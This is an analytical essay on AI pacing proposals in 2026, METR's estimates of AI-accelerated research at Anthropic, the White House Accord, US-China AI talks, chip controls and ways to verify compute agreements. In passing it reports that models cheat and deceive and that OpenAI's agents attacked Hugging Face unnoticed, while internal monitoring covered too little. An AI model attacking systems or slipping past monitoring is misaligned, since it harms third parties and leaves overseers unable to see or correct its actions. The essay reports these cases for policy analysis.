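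Amodei saw little point in the slowdown many people called for in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can study these problems directly, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Any plan to use a lead for safety depends on having useful work to do in the extra time, and his argument is that such work now exists.

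The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
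3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of the other developers. Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training. He also argued that developers could slow down together without losing commercial advantage or the American lead. The commercial claim is plausible for companies inside the agreement, because they would all slow down. Keeping the American lead depends on China, whose developers could catch up unless they slowed down too or could not get enough chips.

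### How fast was AI research speeding up?

The best outside evidence for Amodei's first reason came two months later, from METR's study of his own company, Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

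The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

A doubling of the rate of progress matters because Anthropic had made it a threshold in its safety policy. The company counts the rate as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. If developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, the yearly gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would then fit two years of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a rate and automated research plausibly accounts for much of it.

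In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

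Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had done. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the first is about the direction of the research and the second is about one model.

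The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic has promised to delay as front-runner only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to build a comparable model, and Amodei had written in September that recursive self-improvement was starting "across the industry". It has promised to match its competitors' caution only if there is strong evidence that all of them are careful. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race where developers can see little of what the others are doing.

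### Support, scorn and competition law

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI, supported the idea of slowing down. President Trump did not, and on 14 September, two days after the essay, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

Other critics objected to a leading company setting the pace for everyone else. A limit on progress could preserve the companies' current ranking, with Anthropic near the top, and large companies can comply with new rules more easily than small ones. Amodei mentions that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit itself. His interest in the outcome is a reason for someone else to write the rules, but it does not make the danger less real. Cotra, who does not work for a developer, had called for common rules before he did. METR also has some interest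 in the outcome, because Amodei names it as an example of the evaluators that companies should let in.

The second step of Amodei's plan may also be illegal without government help, though he says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed to release models later or train them more slowly, customers would get less than they would under competition, as they do under a cartel.

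Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. In 1969 American car makers settled a case in which the government accused them of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. That agreement was against the public interest, whereas an AI slowdown might serve it, but a court would be wary of letting companies judge whether their own agreement did.

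A company can still slow down alone, and courts do not usually punish rivals for acting alike without an agreement. Each company can therefore make a conditional promise like Anthropic's, saying publicly what it will do if others are careful. Such promises are too vague to settle how long a pause should last or who must start it.

The government could remove the obstacle. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against competition claims. Congress could instead impose the same limit on every developer, making an agreement unnecessary. Both options require political leaders who want a slowdown.

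### The White House Accord

Trump signed a safety accord with the developers on 29 September, two weeks after his "hoax" remark. The other signers were six AI companies, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia attended the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later.

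The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits the companies to four layers of control over their most advanced models: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding". Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* explains that it creates no legally binding rules. The accord also sets no deadlines. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

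All four layers concern how carefully a company works, and none limits how fast. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". This fairly describes the layers a company runs itself, but an independent audit could be worth more if the auditors could choose what to examine and publish what they found. OpenAI already had internal monitoring when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the monitoring covered too little of the work, which a good auditor might have noticed.

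The Accord probably avoided the competition-law problem because it committed companies to so little. Companies can all agree to hire auditors without agreeing to sell less. The Accord also put a president who opposed talk of extinction on record as wanting outside checks, which supporters of a law can cite.

### From agreement to legislation

By November Amodei was asking Congress to legislate what the companies could not easily arrange among themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an early outline of a law with five principles. Three would mainly let outsiders see what developers are doing, by requiring companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two would slow developers down, one through speed limits that stop AI research from becoming fully self-improving and the other through a more measured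 pace at the frontier.

Limiting the speed of AI development requires an agreed way to measure it. METR had far better access to Anthropic than a regulator would normally get, but its estimates still ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of speed. If a law forbade developers to double their previous pace, Anthropic and the government could cite different analyses to dispute whether Anthropic had broken it. Lawmakers might find it easier to limit something they can count, such as computing power or the number of AI systems doing research, though developers would then look for ways to get more from what they were allowed.

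Amodei still regards a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In the race model's terms, he sees high enmity between democracies and their rivals, and wants to lower the risk without giving up the lead. He also thinks competition can improve safety. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

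This "race to the top" is a real possibility, but the simplest models leave it out because they assume that safety never helps a competitor win. Amodei's evidence for it is mostly his own experience. Such a race should work best for practices that recruits and customers can see, and less well for an expensive delay inside a secret training programme.

### Did anyone slow down?

OpenAI's pauses in August, which began before Amodei's proposal, are the clearest case of a developer slowing its research. No comparable delay is known to have resulted from the proposal or the Accord. Anthropic says it has taken several first steps towards the five principles and hopes to formalise them. Most concretely, it has begun working with embedded evaluators. But it also released Mythos 5.2 in November, while METR was reporting that the company's research had sped up. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July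 text of its safety policy as current on 2 December, so its formal promises to delay remained as conditional as before.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders can do little to check this. They can see when a model comes out but not when the company meant to release it, and they learn of a paused training run only if the developer tells them. A company could present an ordinary technical delay as caution, or hide a real sacrifice so that rivals would not exploit it.

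Embedded evaluators could answer some of these questions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, according to their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is reasonable if one fears a race. The evidence that would reassure a rival could also help it catch up, which is the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found between states.

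METR could at least publish its conclusions and say where redactions mattered, so a rival that trusted METR would not need to see the data. For a slowdown to be believable, the evaluators would have to return regularly and measure progress the same way each time. Anthropic could cut its pace from 2 times the old rate to 1.5 times, and its pace would still be well inside the range that METR reported in November.

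## The United States and China: incident channel, dialogue and chip controls

If American developers slowed down together, Chinese developers would have time to catch up. How much this matters depends on how far behind they are and whether their government is trying to reach superintelligence first. In 2026 the two governments resumed direct talks about AI. They agreed to hold a dialogue and to alert each other to serious incidents, while the United States tightened its limits on the chips Chinese developers can use.

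### A lead of months

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a committee of the House of Representatives in April that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by "several months or more" (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). There may be no gap in cybersecurity, where two evaluations have found Chinese systems level with the best American ones.

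The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones need more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites does not show the overall gap between the countries, but the biggest sites matter most here because training an advanced model usually takes many chips working together.

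American companies are also outspending Chinese ones. Chan reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American builders of data centres plan to spend $650 billion in 2026.

Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones by making their models more efficient, renting chips abroad and probably using smuggled ones. They also use distillation, training a model on the output of a better one. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so far, and he credits Chinese researchers with real innovations. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on copying, they would slow down somewhat if the Americans did. This makes a joint slowdown by American developers less risky than it looks.

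### Different goals

Chan thinks the Chinese government wants to use AI in factories, hospitals and public services, with particular emphasis on robots, and is not trying to build AGI. Chinese companies also try to make models cheap to run and often give them away, so that developers around the world will build on them. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five contests between the two countries, including the race to build the most advanced models and the race to bring AI into national security organisations. Hegseth's strategy describes the latter.

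This is limited evidence against the claim that two states are already racing for superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's different course partly to constraints on its industry. A government that plays down AGI because it lacks the chips might change its mind once it has them. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba already talk about trying to reach AGI. A company could also build a dangerous system even if its government had not set that goal.

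China does have a crash programme for chips, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, and Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers. The Chinese leadership prioritised this work after the United States cut off Huawei's chip supply and then, in 2022 and 2023, restricted sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. This sequence closely fits the security dilemma. The United States acted to protect its lead, and China responded with a national effort that will make China harder to hold back later.

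Some Americans who warned of an AI race also sold the technology for it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and that both won several contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Despite the companies' commercial interest, the warnings had some basis, since Chinese security agencies were also looking for military uses of AI. But Scale's chief executive told Congress that China was spending three times as much as the United States, and by 2026 private American spending was far ahead.

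### How far security bodies direct Chinese developers

The Chinese army buys AI from private companies, much as the Pentagon does. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contracts that the army awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but newer private firms and civilian universities also won contracts.

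Chinese law gives the state more power over these suppliers than American law gives the Pentagon. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the intelligence services, so a Chinese developer could hardly refuse a request in public and then sue, as Anthropic did. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was already helping China's military and intelligence services. The official spoke anonymously, and the American government had its own reasons to cast suspicion on a successful rival.

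The Chinese government can also slow companies down. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. The assessors pay close attention to political content, so the rule more clearly protects the Communist Party than it reduces the risk of losing control of AI. Still, China has a published, compulsory check before release, while the American framework is voluntary and secret.

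This evidence shows security bodies acting as customers and regulators with strong legal power over developers, but not running a project to build superintelligence. Such a project could still exist without public evidence, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme inside a civilian drug company. But a superintelligence project would be harder to hide because it would probably need data centres much larger than Horinger.

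### Moonshot gives up some capability

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot accepted a loss of capability to limit misuse of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

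The size of this sacrifice depends on the comparison. The model failed 19 per cent of the test's tasks, twice the 9.5 per cent it would have failed otherwise. But Moonshot kept 48 of the 57.5 points it could have gained over the earlier model, giving up about a sixth of the improvement, so the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one.

Moonshot had a practical reason to act during training, because it planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), which it did on 4 November. A company that keeps its weights private can block dangerous requests as they arrive, but anyone who downloads a model can remove such blocks. Leaving the material out of training is harder to undo, though a capable user could train some of it back in.

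Moonshot was behind its American competitors and is not known to have had any promise from them. In the simplest race models, a company in that position cuts safety, so the decision counts against the claim that competitors must reject every safety measure that would set them back. But it is only one decision, made by a company, and the measure limits what criminals can do with a model. It would do little to stop a model from escaping its operators' control.

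### The September agreement

Before September 2026, the two governments had little concrete agreement on AI. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, and Trump's side spoke of "standard guardrails", but The Next Web reported that the summit produced no signed text on AI and no schedule for talks.

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue of the year in September, during trade negotiations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing covered in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and that the US side proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Economic officials, rather than generals or intelligence chiefs, therefore led the talks.

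Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account on 25 or 26 September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a reference to systems far beyond human ability. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the same two agreements but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side, and they otherwise match almost word for word.

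Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. These details matter because a foreign government could mistake an attack on its country, similar to the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, for an act of war. A warning might prevent that, but OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack while it was happening, and a government cannot warn another about an attack that its own developers have not noticed.

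The two sides also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 28 September, three days after the visit ended, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. The spokesman also said China would keep talking to the United States.

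### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. On 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been the most useful item for preventing loss of control, because each country would want the other's tests to work.

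No announcement of such an exchange followed. After the meeting, Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was a small change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails.

Bessent gave the most specific account in a television interview the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

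The Chinese version is much vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article does not mention military decisions, guardrails or the incident channel.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written statement, September | Written statement, September |
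| Channel for incidents | Written statement, September | Written statement, September |
| Sharing ways to test models | Bessent's expectation before Shenzhen | Not mentioned |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | Not mentioned |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Only a general call for human control |

Bessent's two descriptions of the military understanding also differ in what they would prohibit. If humans must take part in every military decision, armies could not use an automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person can react. If the rule covers only the launch of major operations, AI could choose many of the targets once a person had ordered the attack. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would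 work.

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden reached a narrower but firmer agreement. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The new understanding would cover far more weapons, but so far only American officials have described it. It may also require little change from the United States, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires human judgment. In February, the administration that reached this understanding had refused to let Anthropic write a limit on autonomous weapons into a contract.

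On 10 November Bessent was still describing the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and neither government has since announced that it is running. That is not unusually slow. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened at the end of August 1963, about ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement to create it, and by early December 2026 ten weeks had passed since the agreement on the AI channel. But the hotline agreement specified the circuits and equipment, while no details of the AI channel have been published. A channel also helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

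### New chip rules on the day of the meeting

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere. On 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that supplying advanced chips for a data centre now requires a licence if the centre provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Sellers also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many American users.

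The Commerce Department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's Treasury, which negotiated the incident channel, therefore also helped write the restriction. The council's role is the clearest sign in these months of security officials shaping policy towards China, and they pushed to protect the American lead.

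The timing may have more to do with concerns in Washington than with Shenzhen. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that many lawmakers thought the existing controls were full of loopholes, and the House had already passed a bill on renting chips remotely. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power to Chinese customers, was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

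In Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he was objecting to global rules that could control or stifle the technology. He could hold that view and still want a few guardrails with China, but it makes an agreement to slow down unlikely while he is president.

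### Do chip controls buy time for safety?

Supporters of the controls argue that a longer American lead gives developers time for safety work. Amodei's plan depends on such a lead. The Horinger estimate suggests that the controls have an effect. China has enough electricity for much larger data centres but not enough chips. Chan explains that its factories struggle to make advanced chips partly because they cannot buy the best Dutch chipmaking machines.

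Chan thinks the controls have slowed China in the short term but may speed up its chip industry in the long run. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41 per cent. Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, plans to deliver 500,000. American officials now allow China to buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, but Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they try to build their own. He still considers Chinese chipmakers "probably many years behind".

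In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety equals the lead divided by the runner-up's enmity, so the effect of chip controls depends on how they change both. If the United States has a lead of 0.2 and China's enmity is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If controls lengthen the lead to 0.3 and change nothing else, the chance falls to 25 per cent. But if China also comes to see an American victory as twice as bad, its enmity rises to 0.8 and the chance rises to about 62 per cent. Controls that China sees as an attempt to keep it down permanently could therefore make the race more dangerous even though they lengthen the lead.

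The model also assumes that the front-runner uses its whole lead for safety. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* includes a recording of Trump saying that the United States is leading China "by a lot". The chip controls have so far given the United States time, but nobody has promised to use it for safety, and Trump's government has not proposed using any of the lead to slow down. American developers could not easily slow down on their own either, since each also has close American rivals whom the controls do not hold back.

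The chip controls could still be useful in a negotiation, because the United States could offer to relax them in return for limits on training. That offer loses value as Chinese chips improve. The controls have also pushed Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips, and each gain in efficiency makes it harder to enforce an agreement by counting chips.

### Counting chips

An agreement to slow down would probably start with hardware, because only a few factories can make advanced AI chips and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts estimate was used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Owners would have to put any group of chips more powerful than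 16 Nvidia H100s under monitoring.

Arithmetic shows why they set the second limit so low. An H100 typically performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, but a thousand hidden chips could do it in a month.

Nobody knows to within a thousand how many AI chips are in China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024. Inspectors could count new chips if Nvidia, Huawei and the factories that make their chips opened their records. Older chips would still be uncounted, but they would matter less as they wore out and newer ones became much faster. They would also matter less if a ban covered only the very largest training runs, so such a ban would be easier to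 check than one starting at 10²⁴ FLOP.

The November chip rule might help a little with verifying an agreement. It requires foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, so the American government will collect some of the records that inspectors would want. But China has no access to these records, and an agreement between equals would need records that both sides could see.

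### Inspecting data centres

Outsiders can already find the largest data centres. Satellite images show their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and Epoch AI has used such images and public documents to map large sites. Smaller sites underground or inside ordinary factories would be harder to spot, so an agreement would also need intelligence work and protection for people who report violations.

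Inspectors could check the serial numbers of chips in a known data centre against a register. This requires no new technology, but it does require permission, which neither country has offered the other. A company could also confirm the location of its chips remotely by measuring how long signals take to reach them. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could do this.

China has shown how it might react to such features. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor", after American lawmakers called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied it. A device that reassures one government can look like spying equipment to the other, especially if only one of them designed it. The Americans and Soviets had a similar problem with their missile scanner and solved it by agreeing on the procedures.

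### Checking what chips are doing

The difficult part is distinguishing forbidden from permitted work on the same chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that could back one another up. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

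A monitoring device could sit on the cables between groups of chips and keep a tamper-proof fingerprint of the data that passes. The owner would declare what the chips were doing. Inspectors would then pick parts of the record at random and rerun them on a small computer that both sides trust, inside the building. If the results matched the fingerprints, the inspectors would know the declaration was true without taking away the model or the data.

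Random checks can detect cheating even if they cover little of the work. Suppose that a cheat uses 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre for a forbidden training run. An inspector who examines one chip's record has a 99 per cent chance of missing the run, but one who examines 300 has only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰), however many chips the data centre contains. This works only for declared chips, so it can't detect training in a data centre that the inspectors don't know about.

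One technical problem with rerunning the work is that the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. If inspectors allow for such differences, an operator might cheat within that margin. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) made progress on this for models that are answering users. Its method almost always detected when an operator had swapped in a heavily compressed version of a model, using about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. Inspectors would still need an equally reliable test for training.

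| What to check | How | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Factory and sales records | Possible now if manufacturers cooperate |
| Smuggled or hidden chips | Intelligence, whistleblowers | Large uncertainty |
| Large data centres | Satellites, then visits | Satellites work; no right to visit |
| Location of chips | Timing of signals | Optional software exists; China is suspicious |
| Use of chips | Monitoring devices and reruns | Mostly unbuilt or untested |

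Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies they describe still have to be built or tested against determined cheats. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful, concluding that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. The difference depends partly on what an agreement requires. States could check a cap on the size of data centres with methods they mostly have, but they could not yet check a promise to test every powerful model before using it, at least not without revealing a great deal.

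The outside evaluators who worked at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 offer a partial substitute, since people with enough access can learn what a developer is doing without special devices. But the companies invited these evaluators and decided what they could publish. A Chinese inspector at an American laboratory, or an American inspector at DeepSeek, would be less welcome.

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

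Other governments have tried to cooperate on AI safety without the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

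The Paris Call includes two leading American developers, so its incident alerts could be useful even though the US government did not join. However, no government that could order those developers to slow down is part of it.

Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked all countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). China has said it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance but has not said whether it would let UN inspectors into its data centres. The United States has rejected global control of AI and asked the G20, the group of the largest economies, not to regulate it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
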